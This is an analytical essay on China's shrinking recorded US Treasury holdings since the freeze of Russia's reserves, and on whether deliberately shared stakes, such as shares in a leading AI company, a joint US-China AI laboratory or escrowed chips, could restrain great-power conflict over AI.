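After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies froze the Russian central bank's assets in their countries. *China's Dollar Dilemma* (Greene 2024) puts the total at $300 billion to $350 billion, including more than $65 billion in dollars. Most of the rest was in euros. Russia had spent years moving its reserves out of dollars, but holding euros did not protect it from the freeze.

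The United States had previously frozen the reserves of smaller countries such as Iran and Afghanistan, but never those of a great power. Chinese officials now had reason to think a freeze of their own reserves was more likely. They could also see that having large reserves abroad that could be frozen had not deterred Russia from invading Ukraine, although Moscow may not have expected Europe to join the freeze.

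Yu Yongding, the former central bank adviser who had warned of catastrophe if Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed, recommended that China hold fewer Treasuries because of the risk of American sanctions. In April 2024 a study in the journal of a leading state think tank warned that China's official dollar assets were "increasingly becoming 'hostages.'" He Fan had used the same image in 2006 because he worried that the dollar would fall, whereas the 2024 study cited what had happened to Russia.

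Several researchers at Chinese state think tanks favored putting the money into euros and yen. The Chinese economist Yu Yongding doubted that this made sense because he thought those currencies carried much the same political risk as the dollar.

There may not be enough euro and yen bonds for China to move much of its reserves out of dollars. Greene estimates that China's dollar reserves were worth around $1.9 trillion, while foreigners held about $2 trillion of eurozone government debt and $1.2 trillion of Japan's. If China had moved half its dollars, it would have had to buy bonds equal to almost a third of everything foreigners owned in both markets. European and Japanese officials might well have resisted purchases that drove up their currencies. Russia had bought renminbi assets, but China cannot diversify into its own currency.

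No foreign government can seize gold stored in a vault in China. China's central bank added to its gold every month from November 2022 to April 2024, and gold's share of its reserves rose from 3.4% to 4.9%. It resumed buying after a six-month pause. By the end of 2025 it held 74.15 million ounces, according to Mint.

China's gold purchases were small next to its foreign exchange reserves. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Finding China in the U.S. TIC Data*, Setser puts them at a little over 10 million ounces since the freeze, which even at $3,000 an ounce would have cost about $30 billion, or less than 1% of the reserves. Most of the increase in the value of China's gold came from the rising price. Many analysts suspect that the central bank owns more gold than it discloses, but nobody outside China can say how much.

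### The recorded holdings

China's recorded Treasury holdings peaked at about $1.32 trillion in November 2013. They declined in 2016, when Beijing was defending the renminbi, recovered in 2017, and fell again during the first tariff war. They have been below $1 trillion since April 2022. Japan overtook China as the largest foreign holder in 2019, and the United Kingdom, where many international investors keep their bonds, moved into second place in March 2025.

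| End of month | China's recorded Treasuries | All foreign-held Treasuries | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | $1,165 billion | $6.3 trillion | 18.5% |
| May 2025 | $733 billion | $9.02 trillion | 8.1% |
| September 2025 | $699 billion | $9.24 trillion | 7.6% |
| February 2026 | $694 billion | $9.49 trillion | 7.3% |
| May 2026 | $659 billion | $9.37 trillion | 7.0% |
| September 2026 | $564 billion | $9.24 trillion | 6.1% |

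The figures for May 2025 to May 2026 come from the U.S. Treasury, and those for September 2026 from The Standard's *Foreign holdings of US Treasuries fall in September*. China's share has fallen by two-thirds since 2018, and about half of that decline came from other foreign holders buying more. If China had kept its holdings at $1,165 billion, its share would still have dropped to about 12.6%.

The decline has not been steady. Holdings rose by about $8 billion in May 2026 from an 18-year low in April (Ma, *China increases holdings of US Treasuries despite diversification trend*, 2026). They then fell for four months in a row, by a total of $95 billion. September's figure was the lowest since July 2008 (Yicai Global, *China Cuts US Treasury Holdings in September to Lowest Level*, 2026).

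### Prices, revisions and custody

The U.S. Treasury reports holdings at market value, so China's recorded holdings can fall by more than it sells. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, and an index of Treasury prices fell by 2.2%, according to Mint's *Foreign Holdings of US Treasuries Decline by Most Since March*. Foreigners bought a net $81 billion of Treasuries that month, yet the value of their holdings fell by $75.5 billion. If China's bonds also lost 2.2%, lower prices explain about $13 billion of the $27 billion decline in its holdings. The price effect is probably smaller, because China holds some short-term debt, which loses little value when rates rise.

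The U.S. Treasury also revises its estimates, and it later cut its figure for China's June 2025 holdings by $25 billion, much as it did the figure for May. For July 2008, the month that news reports now use for comparison, American officials estimated $519 billion at the time, while The Standard gives $550 billion.

The largest uncertainty is how many Treasuries China holds through custodians in other countries. For years Setser counted most of the Treasuries recorded in Belgium as China's, because Euroclear, a large securities custodian in which China's State Administration of Foreign Exchange owns a stake, is based there. Belgian investors bought almost no Treasuries directly, so the bonds must have come from elsewhere, and the Belgian total rose and fell with China's reserves.

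Setser now considers that method out of date. Since about 2020, Treasuries recorded in Belgium, Luxembourg, France and the United Kingdom have all risen together. He thinks China spread its bonds among more custodians, partly because the freeze showed that when a frozen bond at Euroclear matures, the money goes into an account that pays its owner no interest.

Setser therefore attributes about 20% of the Treasuries in those four places to China. They held $2.25 trillion in May 2026, so China's share would be about $450 billion, bringing its total that month to about $1.1 trillion. He also plotted a 30% share, which on the May figures would bring the total to $1.33 trillion. That is slightly more than China's recorded peak in 2013, although that record also left out bonds China held in Belgium.

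China may also hold agency debt through custodians in other countries. American custodians hold about $150 billion of it for China, down from more than $250 billion a few years ago. Holdings in France and Luxembourg rose as China's fell, and Canada's jumped around 2020. Someone in the market told Setser that Canada's rise looked suspicious. His central estimate of China's agency holdings is about $300 billion. His upper limit is $500 billion, though he thinks that is a bit too high.

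These estimates are partly circular. Setser starts with reserves that have barely changed and a dollar share that he thinks has barely changed. Because the bonds in American custody have fallen, he looks for the difference in other countries. Adding it brings dollar assets to between 50% and 55% of the reserves, about the share China last disclosed. This shows that the figures can be reconciled, but it doesn't rule out that China sold, because hedge funds, pension funds and other central banks use the same custodians. EconoTimes' *China-Attributed U.S. Treasury Holdings Fall to $590.7 Billion* (2026) notes that the recent increases in Belgium and Canada do not show that China was the buyer. Setser says he has less confidence in the new method than in the old one.

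Other analysts take the decline closer to face value. The U.S. Treasury's annual survey shows mainland China's holdings of all American securities falling from $1,844 billion in June 2015 to $1,279 billion in June 2025. The Singapore bank DBS called this a state-led shift that could eventually weigh on the dollar, according to EconoTimes' *Treasury Data Show Mainland China's U.S. Securities Holdings Fell 31%* (2026). The survey has the same custody problem as the monthly figures. But China's American shares were worth only 4% more in 2025 than in 2015, although American share prices roughly tripled, so Chinese investors must have sold many shares or moved them to other custodians.

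### Dollars held by the state banks

Much of China's dollar wealth is outside the central bank's bond holdings. Exporters are again selling large amounts of dollars for renminbi, and state banks now buy most of them. Setser (2026) reports in *China is not dumping US Treasuries* that the state banks and the central bank together bought more than $100 billion of foreign currency in December 2025, a record. Purchases in January were only slightly smaller. Official reserves barely grew, because the dollars went onto the banks' books. The central bank's gold purchases in December were far smaller, at 30,000 ounces worth well under $200 million.

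Besides the $1.8 trillion in the reserves, Setser counts about $1.1 trillion in dollar assets at the state commercial banks. The policy banks, which lend for foreign projects such as ports and power plants, may hold nearly another $1 trillion in foreign loans, mostly in dollars. He also counts most of the China Investment Corporation's $450 billion in foreign assets. In total, the Chinese state may own more dollar assets outside its reserves than in them.

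The individual numbers are rough because China last disclosed the dollar share of its reserves for 2019, and the policy banks publish nothing useful about the currencies they lend in. Setser's general argument is stronger, since a country with a current account surplus of at least $735 billion a year must be acquiring foreign assets. The surplus does not show which currency those assets are in, because a bank that has bought dollars can exchange them for euros. But China manages its exchange rate mainly against the dollar, and about 70% of the state banks' foreign-currency assets are in dollars, according to published data.

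Washington would find some of these dollars harder to seize than Treasuries. A Chinese bank's loan to Zambia is a claim on Zambia and is not recorded at the Federal Reserve, though the repayments may pass through American banks. The United States could cut off the Chinese banks themselves, but the damage would spread through the many American and European institutions they do business with. Greene cites media reports that American officials had decided against sanctions on two of China's largest state banks because they feared for financial stability at home. If those reports are right, China's ties to the dollar system did restrain Washington through its banks' business with other banks, though no comparable report says its Treasury bonds did.

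War on the Rocks describes the shift as a systematic effort by Beijing to push dollars into the banking system. One possible motive is protection from sanctions. Setser gave other motives in an earlier article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Large reserves drew attention to China's intervention in the currency market, and people in China asked why the state was financing a country it did not regard as a strategic friend. Lending through the policy banks brought contracts for Chinese companies and more influence abroad.

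### Advice to the banks in 2026

On February 9, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators had told some of the country's largest banks to limit their purchases of Treasuries and banks with large positions to reduce them. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Urges Banks to Curb US Treasuries Exposure on Market Risk* (2026), the regulators gave the advice verbally in the preceding weeks and exempted the state's own holdings. Macao News' *China tells banks to scale back US Treasury exposure, report says* explained that the regulators set no targets or deadlines and presented the advice as risk management.

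The advice set off speculation that China was preparing a larger sale. But Chinese banks held only about $298 billion of dollar bonds of all kinds in September 2025, according to The Standard's *China tells banks to curb US Treasury exposure amid market risks*. Paul Donovan, an economist at UBS, told clients that the banks were not major players in the Treasury market (Fortune, 2026).

By the summer, Chinese banks were buying Treasuries again. *In a shift in strategy Chinese banks are buying US Treasuries* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan, attributed the purchases to the profit banks could make by paying large depositors 3% to 4% on their dollars and earning 4.76% on a ten-year Treasury. Chinese government bonds yielded very little, and one banker described a "famine" of attractive safe assets. The higher deposit rates also encouraged exporters to keep their dollars, which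 slowed the renminbi's rise at a time when officials seemed to want that. Reuters could not determine how much the banks had bought, so the purchases may have been small.

Beijing would probably have stopped these purchases if it had meant February's advice as the start of a retreat from American debt. Officials concerned about losses on Treasuries had reason to warn the banks during a volatile winter and then tolerate purchases at higher yields.

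### Removing a hostage or managing a portfolio

China may be reducing its recorded Treasury holdings so that Washington has less to freeze if the two countries fight over Taiwan. That would raise W, the part of the loss that Beijing could avoid, and lower the financial cost of an attack. Or China's reserve managers may simply want better returns and less risk from a heavily indebted borrower.

China's recorded Treasury holdings dropped below $1 trillion two months after the freeze on Russia's reserves, which is consistent with fear of a similar freeze. But falling bond prices could also explain part of the decline. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and Treasuries lost about 12% of their value that year, or $120 billion on holdings of $1 trillion. China's recorded holdings had also been falling, with interruptions, since 2013, when few people imagined a freeze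 of a great power's reserves.

Moving Treasuries to custodians in Europe and Canada would do little to protect China's holdings in a war over Taiwan, because those governments joined the freeze on Russia and the bonds remain entries in the American system. It might help in a dispute with Washington alone if European courts and officials refused to cooperate. It also makes the holdings harder to count, which would suit Beijing whether it wanted to avoid domestic criticism or was preparing for sanctions.

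Ordinary portfolio management explains several other changes better than fear of a freeze does. Agency debt pays slightly more than Treasuries but is just as easy to freeze, and China holds more of it than before 2020, if Setser's estimates are right. Chinese economists also give financial reasons for selling. Shao Yu, at Fudan University, compared the growth of American debt to a Ponzi scheme, according to Mint. Central banks that have no dispute with Washington have also cut back. Brookings finds that central banks buy relatively fewer Treasuries when the dollar share of their reserves drifts too far from its target, but also that countries more distant from the United States politically hold smaller shares of Treasuries. Japan, an American ally, sold some in the summer of 2026 to support the yen.

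China's recorded holdings of short-term debt rose from $3.3 billion in 2015 to $75.1 billion in 2025, which fits both explanations. Short-term debt is less exposed to price falls, and a government can get its money back quickly by letting the debt mature, without finding a buyer.

The best way to tell the motives apart would be to watch what China buys with the money it takes out of Treasuries. A government preparing for a freeze would move out of euros and yen as well as dollars, and would accept lower returns on gold, oil stockpiles or loans to friendly countries. It would also order its state banks to cut their dollar assets, at least those held in the United States. A portfolio manager would move among Western assets as yields changed and would buy Treasuries again when they became attractive. Gold purchases of tens of billions of dollars a month, or a fall in the banks' dollar assets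 while American yields were high, would be strong evidence that China was preparing for a conflict. Neither has appeared in the published figures.

The fear of a freeze probably explains the gold purchases and some of the changes in custody, but the larger movements of money seem to follow the exchange rate and the search for yield. The state as a whole is still adding dollars. China also has less at stake relative to its economy. Its dollar reserves are larger than they were in 2007, but its economy has grown faster, so they are now only about 9% of GDP, a much smaller share.

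A sudden Chinese withdrawal from Treasuries before a war would be hard to detect in time. The U.S. Treasury published its September 2026 figures on November 18, seven weeks after the month ended, and they may cover only about half of China's Treasuries.

Neither government has acted as if it had a duty to the other to preserve the arrangement. American officials froze Russia's reserves although they could expect this to alarm China, one of their largest creditors. China has cut its recorded holdings of Treasuries by more than half since 2013 without seeking Washington's agreement. In 2009 Hillary Clinton publicly urged Beijing to keep buying Treasuries. China's recorded holdings fell by almost a fifth in the year to September 2026, but the published accounts of that year's three meetings between Trump and Xi mention no such request.

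## What the record implies for shared stakes in AI

China's stake in the United States was a by-product of its currency policy. Two proposals from 2025 would deliberately create stakes in a rival's assets or projects to give both sides a reason for restraint. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting people and governments worldwide own shares in the companies that build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do most of the mental work that people do. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the American and Chinese governments back a single laboratory and share what it makes.

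### Shares in the leading company

In Bostrom's fullest version, one American company leads the field and anybody can buy its shares, including governments that Washington regards as rivals. He suggests capping any single country's stake at perhaps 20%. All classes of shares earn profits, but they carry different numbers of votes, for example one, ten and a thousand. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI could buy the others.

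A rival could therefore receive a large share of the profits with little control over the company. If the company had 900 shares with one vote each, 90 with ten votes each and 10 with a thousand votes each, a country holding 200 of the one-vote shares would receive 20% of the profits and cast 1.7% of the votes.

Foreign owners would also want protection against expropriation, since the US government might nationalize a company that had become immensely profitable or vital to national security. American leaders would promise not to nationalize the company or tax it punitively, ideally in laws and treaties. The company could place some data centers abroad, where host governments could seize them if the US government broke the promise. Bostrom also suggests data centers that would keep running only while enough countries send a coded signal.

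His claims about conflict are modest. He thinks shareholding would give rivals an alternative to resentment, might make them somewhat less willing to run a risky race, and would free them from the need to compete regardless of the consequences or turn to sabotage. He concedes that China might build its own AGI even if it owned many shares and trusted Washington to respect them. He thinks it would step back only in unusual circumstances, for instance if everyone could see that racing carried an extreme risk of catastrophe.

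Bostrom relies on financial interdependence, though he does not mention China's Treasuries. He argues that powerful people who own part of the AI company, in the United States or abroad, would oppose a government attacking or seizing it because they would lose money. He compares this to multinational companies bringing prominent local families into a project in a country with unreliable courts.

### One laboratory for two governments

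Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, start from the danger of an AI race, in which a country that sees its rival about to gain an unbeatable military lead has a reason to attack first. Governments could agree to build fewer nuclear missiles because they could spend the money on something more useful. They are much less likely to give up AI, which could bring new medicines and great wealth as well as weapons.

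A trained AI model is a computer file, however, and its owner can copy it almost for free. Neither country would have a decisive advantage if the leader gave each new model to the other, but either government could secretly keep its best model and hand over a worse one. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory so good that nobody has a better model to hide. They imagine merging a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and having both governments put their AI investment into the merged company.

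The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The two countries would also split inference compute, the computing power used to run a finished model, roughly equally. Otherwise, a government with a ten-thousandth of the other's computing power could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies of the same model.

Goldstein and Salib claim more than Bostrom does. They expect the laboratory to preserve the balance of power, greatly reduce the risk of war, and let its researchers take more care over safety because neither country would fear falling behind. They argue that neither government would have a lead to exploit or fear, and they do not invoke financial interdependence. The laboratory would still give each country something to lose, which is its supply of future models.

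### A bond, a share and the technology itself

Suppose China put $65 billion into Treasuries and the same amount into shares of an American AI company, and the company's value then rose tenfold. The Treasuries would still pay back $65 billion plus interest, while the shares would be worth $650 billion. The Treasuries would give China a stake in the United States staying solvent and the dollar keeping its value, while the shares would give it a stake in the company's success and so a reason not to sabotage it.

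The American government would still gain more from the company's success than a foreign shareholder would. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, it collects $21 of every $100 in profit. Of the remaining $79, an owner of 5% of the shares would get $3.95, and even an owner of 20% would get only $15.80.

Neither a bond nor a share lets its owner use the technology. Washington could allow Chinese investors to collect dividends while forbidding the company to sell its best products in China, and Bostrom expects that a host government might do so. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude chatbot, already keeps its products out of China and Hong Kong. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou 2026), the company's prospectus warns that Washington could further restrict its dealings with Chinese-linked customers and that Beijing could limit access to American models in return.

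This limits how much shares can reduce the fear of war. If Chinese leaders worry that American AI could one day disable their nuclear forces, dividends would not make them safer. Addressing that worry would require access to comparable technology, which only the joint laboratory offers.

### What a 5% holding is worth

Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, the first leading AI developer to do so. Its shares opened at $111.50. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) gave different values for the company at that price, so they must have counted the shares differently. The shares closed that day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.3 trillion, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic Closes First Trading Day at $97.17, 17% Above IPO Price*. A 5% holding at the closing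 price is worth about $65 billion.

The table compares this with China's holdings of American debt. China's economy was worth about $3.5 trillion at the end of 2007 and is now about $20 trillion.

| Holding | Value | Share of China's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| All US bonds, August 2007 (Setser's estimate) | $1 trillion | about a third |
| Recorded Treasuries, end of 2007 | $478 billion | 14% |
| Recorded Treasuries, September 2026 | $564 billion | 2.8% |
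| 20% of Anthropic | $260 billion | 1.3% |
| 5% of Anthropic | $65 billion | 0.3% |

China's American bonds did not clearly restrain it. A holding would have to be worth about $6.7 trillion, or five times the value of the whole company, to be as large relative to China's economy as those bonds were in 2007.

### Varying the value and the risk of confiscation

In the hostage condition, G < p × (L − W), L is the value of a 5% holding and p is the chance that Washington confiscates it after a hostile act. The next table gives the largest gain that the risk of losing the holding would outweigh if China could withdraw nothing (W = 0).

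| Value of the company | 5% holding | 10% chance of confiscation | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.3 trillion | $65 billion | $6.5 billion | $32.5 billion | $58.5 billion |
| $5 trillion | $250 billion | $25 billion | $125 billion | $225 billion |
| $20 trillion | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $500 billion | $900 billion |

A company would become worth $20 trillion only if its AI could do far more than today's, and that would also raise the gain from stealing its models or crippling its data centers. The $900 billion loss in the bottom row is 4.5% of China's GDP, but it may therefore deter China less than it appears to. If the gain is a fraction g of the company's value V, a 5% holding restrains China only if g × V is less than p × 0.05 × V, where p is the chance of confiscation. V cancels out, so with a 90% chance of confiscation the gain must be below 4.5% of the company's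 value, whether the company is worth $1 trillion or $20 trillion. A 20% holding would raise the limit to 18%. If Chinese leaders thought, as Goldstein and Salib do, that coming second could mean annihilation, no holding would be large enough.

The threat of confiscation also deters China only if it can keep the shares by behaving well. Suppose Beijing saw a 90% chance that Washington would take the shares after a hostile act and a 40% chance of losing them without one. Only the difference of 50 percentage points would deter it, so at today's price the threshold would fall from $58.5 billion to $32.5 billion.

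A 40% chance of confiscation may be too high, but the risk is real. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* describes a sharp increase in government intervention in private companies since Trump returned to office. The increase is only mild evidence of confiscation, because the government could buy a stake without taking anyone's shares. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* points out that the gap between company and state control narrows once developers class their own models as high-risk.

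Bostrom's protections would reduce that risk, but they would also make the shares less useful as a hostage. If treaties and foreign data centers made it impossible for Washington to confiscate shares, it could not do so even after a hostile act. China would then lose money only through the damage it did to the company. An attack that halved Anthropic's value would cost the owner of 5% about $32.5 billion, but if China also owned shares in a competing company, those might rise. Washington has to choose between offering Beijing a safe investment and holding a hostage, and Bostrom mostly chooses the safe investment.

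### Six tests of a stake

The episodes since 2007 suggest six questions to ask about any stake that governments create for restraint.

| Question | Treasuries | Shares in an American AI company | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the stake against the prize? | Large in 2007, but small beside Taiwan | Small | About half of the technology |
| Who has custody? | The United States | The United States, except for assets abroad | Not specified |
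| How fast can the holder leave? | Months for a large sale | Days to months | At once, with a copy of the latest model |
| Can others replace it? | Yes, the Federal Reserve can buy | Yes, other investors can buy | Only with a rival laboratory |
| Are both sides exposed? | Mostly China | Mostly China | Yes |
| Do the people who decide bear the loss? | Weakly | Weakly | Yes, through national security |

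Custody of shares works much as it does for Treasuries. The Depository Trust Company in New York holds nearly all listed American shares on behalf of banks and brokers, so a Chinese owner's claim ultimately depends on an American ledger that Washington can freeze. Goldstein and Salib do not say where their proposed laboratory or its training computers would be. The host country could seize them, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal. Two sites with identical equipment would reduce that danger but make it easier for either country to continue alone.

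A shareholder with some warning could probably sell its stake. A 5% holding in Anthropic is about 670 million shares, and investors traded 851 million on the first day. If trading settled at a tenth of that volume and China limited itself to a tenth of each day's trading to avoid pushing down the price, it would need about four months to sell. W, the part of the stake that China could withdraw, would therefore be small before a sudden act of sabotage and close to the whole stake before a carefully planned attack on Taiwan.

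China also couldn't do much harm by selling. Investors asked for about six times as many shares as Anthropic offered, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (2026), and the company had some $232 billion in cash and short-term investments after the sale. It has promised to spend about $900 billion in the coming years, so a lower share price would eventually make raising money more expensive. But China would do far more harm by withholding magnets.

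A joint laboratory that made the world's best models would be as hard to replace as the magnets, at least at first. But a government that has copied a finished model can keep it forever, so it could only be threatened with losing access to the next one. A country would lose less by leaving if it had kept strong laboratories of its own. If China's best researchers all worked for the joint laboratory, leaving would set China back by years. A government that worried about being cut off would therefore want to keep a national laboratory going, which would weaken the restraint on that government.

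Shares would expose the United States very little. Americans own hundreds of billions of dollars of Chinese shares, but since January 2025 US rules have restricted investment in private Chinese companies that develop advanced AI, so a matching American stake in China's AI would need a change of policy. Bostrom's idea of placing data centers abroad would expose the United States more, because a host country could take something valuable from an American company. This would protect China only if the host were willing to act on China's behalf.

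Losses on shares would also fall mainly on the state, not on the leaders who make the decisions. Officials at China's sovereign wealth fund drew heavy criticism over their losses on Blackstone, but that is a mild punishment. Bostrom's answer is for political and business elites to invest personally, but Beijing has moved in the opposite direction. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2022 that the Communist Party would block promotions for senior officials whose spouses or children held significant assets abroad, so that foreign governments could not use sanctions to pressure them. The leadership is therefore unlikely to welcome new personal investments that would expose officials to the same pressure.

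### Capital ties and war across many countries

The United States and China are only one pair of countries, and nuclear weapons alone might explain why they have not fought. Political scientists have looked for a link between investment and peace across many pairs. The best-known early study, *Investing in the Peace* (2001) by Erik Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer, examined pairs of countries during the Cold War. It found that those with stronger ties to capital markets had fewer militarized disputes (threats, displays or uses of force), even after accounting for trade, democracy and shared interests.

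Gartzke and his co-authors argued that capital ties help prevent conflict mainly by revealing information. When a leader threatens a rival, investors take fright and money leaves the country. If the leader persists anyway, the rival learns that the threat is serious, and the two can settle before anyone fights. They thought the hostage effect, fear of economic loss, might deter minor contests but would seldom prevent serious ones. If both governments know that a conflict would destroy valuable investments, each can exploit the other's reluctance to fight, so the cost may change who gives way more than it changes the chance of a conflict.

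April 2025 fits this account fairly well. Trump's tariffs frightened bondholders, he retreated for most countries, and observers learned roughly how much market trouble he would tolerate. He also raised the tariff on China, so Beijing learned something different about his resolve toward it. This information came from private investors reacting for their own reasons. Trades by a Chinese state fund that bought shares under a treaty would not provide it, because the fund would act on government orders.

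Later researchers disagreed about how far the finding extends. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Gartzke argued that free capital markets, economic development and similar interests explain the peace among rich democracies better than democracy does. Allan Dafoe replied in 2011 that Gartzke's result for democracy depended on questionable choices in the statistical model, but he did not overturn the finding on capital. Margit Bussmann (2010) found fewer deadly disputes where there was more foreign direct investment, such as foreign-owned factories and businesses, even after allowing for conflict scaring investors away. But Katherine Barbieri (1996) found that between 1870 and 1938, countries with extensive trade ties were more likely to have military disputes with each other.

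This research offers some evidence that open markets help keep peace, but very little that deliberately engineered stakes do. Gartzke's main measures describe how open each country is to foreign capital in general, not how much of a rival's most important company it owns. Governments have hardly ever tried to create stakes of that kind. Countries that expect to stay at peace also tend to open their markets to each other, and no statistical adjustment can fully separate that tendency from the effect of investment on peace.

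Dale Copeland, another political scientist, argued in 1996 that economic ties restrain a government only while it expects them to last. A dependent country that expects its rival to cut it off may see a reason to fight sooner. American chip controls have already given Beijing grounds to expect a cutoff. An American AI company that accepted Chinese shareholders but refused Chinese customers would do little to change that expectation.

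### Objections and replies

Washington has recently moved away from Bostrom's model. The Business Times' *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms* (2026) reported in June that Chinese investors could not take part in the share sale of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company. Citigroup told the other banks that American arms-trade rules excluded buyers from mainland China and Hong Kong. In November several banks refused orders from both places for Anthropic's shares, partly because of the same rules, according to Gestión's *Anthropic excluye a inversionistas de China y Hong Kong*. Anthropic declined to comment.

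Chinese investors bought SpaceX shares once trading began, and the family office of one Chinese technology founder tried to buy Anthropic shares through a trust in the British Virgin Islands. Some Chinese money will therefore reach such companies. But a hidden holding can't reassure Washington, which does not know it exists, and a private founder's loss would not necessarily matter to the Chinese state. A government that wanted its stake to reassure Washington would have to own it openly. It would also need Washington's approval, because an American review committee can block foreign purchases of even some minority stakes.

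Bostrom anticipated that investors from rival countries might need special waivers. He mainly defends his proposal by comparing it with the realistic alternatives. If the US government ran AGI development itself, as it did with the Manhattan Project, about 96% of the world's people would have no share in it, and China would have a stronger reason to race. This is a good argument against nationalization, but it does not show that shares would change China's behavior much, and Bostrom does not claim that they would.

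Critics also doubt that any American government can bind its successors to respect a rival's property. A defender could reply that foreigners still owned $9.24 trillion of Treasuries in September, according to The Standard, which suggests that investors expect the United States to honor its financial promises. But most of those investors are not governments that expect a conflict with Washington. Russia also held dollar assets, and it lost the use of them when it invaded Ukraine. Assets held as a hostage are meant to be frozen in a case like that, but it is hard to persuade the next rival to put its own assets at the same risk.

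Critics also object that the model would hugely reward founders and early investors whose work, they believe, put everyone at risk. Anthropic's chief executive and his six co-founders held stakes worth nearly $150 billion at the sale price, Khaleej Times reported. Governments could tax such fortunes heavily without abandoning the model. The objection matters for restraint because American voters who resented the owners would be less willing to support a guarantee against expropriation. Without the guarantee, foreign shareholders would lose their protection along with the founders.

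Bostrom's objections to an international project like CERN, the European physics laboratory, also apply to the joint laboratory. Governments would have to fund it and would need years to set it up, existing companies would resist it, and secrets would be hard to keep among staff from different countries. Countries could still run separate national projects. On secrecy, Goldstein and Salib argue that leaks between the two owners would be an advantage, since the point is for both to make progress. Their argument does not apply if a model leaks to a third country or a criminal group.

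The hardest problem for the joint laboratory is a secret competitor. The inspection agreement of 2022 worked because American inspectors knew which auditors to visit. Proving that a country has no hidden AI model is much harder. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States. China would have to accept the same scrutiny. Goldstein and Salib hope the joint laboratory would be too far ahead for secret projects to catch up, but that would require both governments to give up most of their independent efforts before they had reason to trust each other.

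The equal split of computing power also conflicts with American policy. The United States introduced its latest limits on China's access to advanced chips on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Washington could reverse those limits as part of a deal, as it did with Nvidia's H20 processor after the magnet shortage, but an equal split would be a much larger concession.

### A hostage from Washington

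Treasuries and shares mainly expose China to risk, but the fear behind these proposals is largely of what the United States might do with a lead in AI. Patell and Guest, researchers at two AI policy institutes, ask how Washington could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy or dominate them. Without that assurance, a rival might start a war to stop the United States from gaining that ability.

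One of their ideas is escrow, in which the United States would place money or other assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. This is closer to Schelling's hostage than China's Treasuries were, because the side making the promise would choose to hand something over. But Patell and Guest doubt that any acceptable sum would be large enough. A $65 billion deposit is about 0.2% of today's American economy. If AI made that economy ten times larger, the deposit would be only 0.02% of it, and the possible gains from breaking the promise would have grown.

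Shared stakes in AI would require assets that stay valuable, and AI chips are one possibility. The United States could house many of them in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if Washington attacked a rival. Unlike a cash deposit, the chips could stay there indefinitely, because Washington could use them in the meantime. Historical treasures are a more speculative option, which might keep their value because AI cannot make more of them.

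Custody is again the weak point. A United States strong enough to overpower its rivals might also take back the chips by force. The host could destroy them at the first sign of an attack, so Washington would have to strike the rival and the escrow site at the same time. That would be harder, but not impossible. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today, and they are not sure that it should.

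They also point out that a hostage might not need to be perfect. China may doubt that a decisive lead in AI is possible, or that the United States would gain one or abuse it. In that case, a modest increase in China's confidence might be enough to make a preventive attack not worth the risk. The arrangement might also need to last only until China caught up, which could take a few years.
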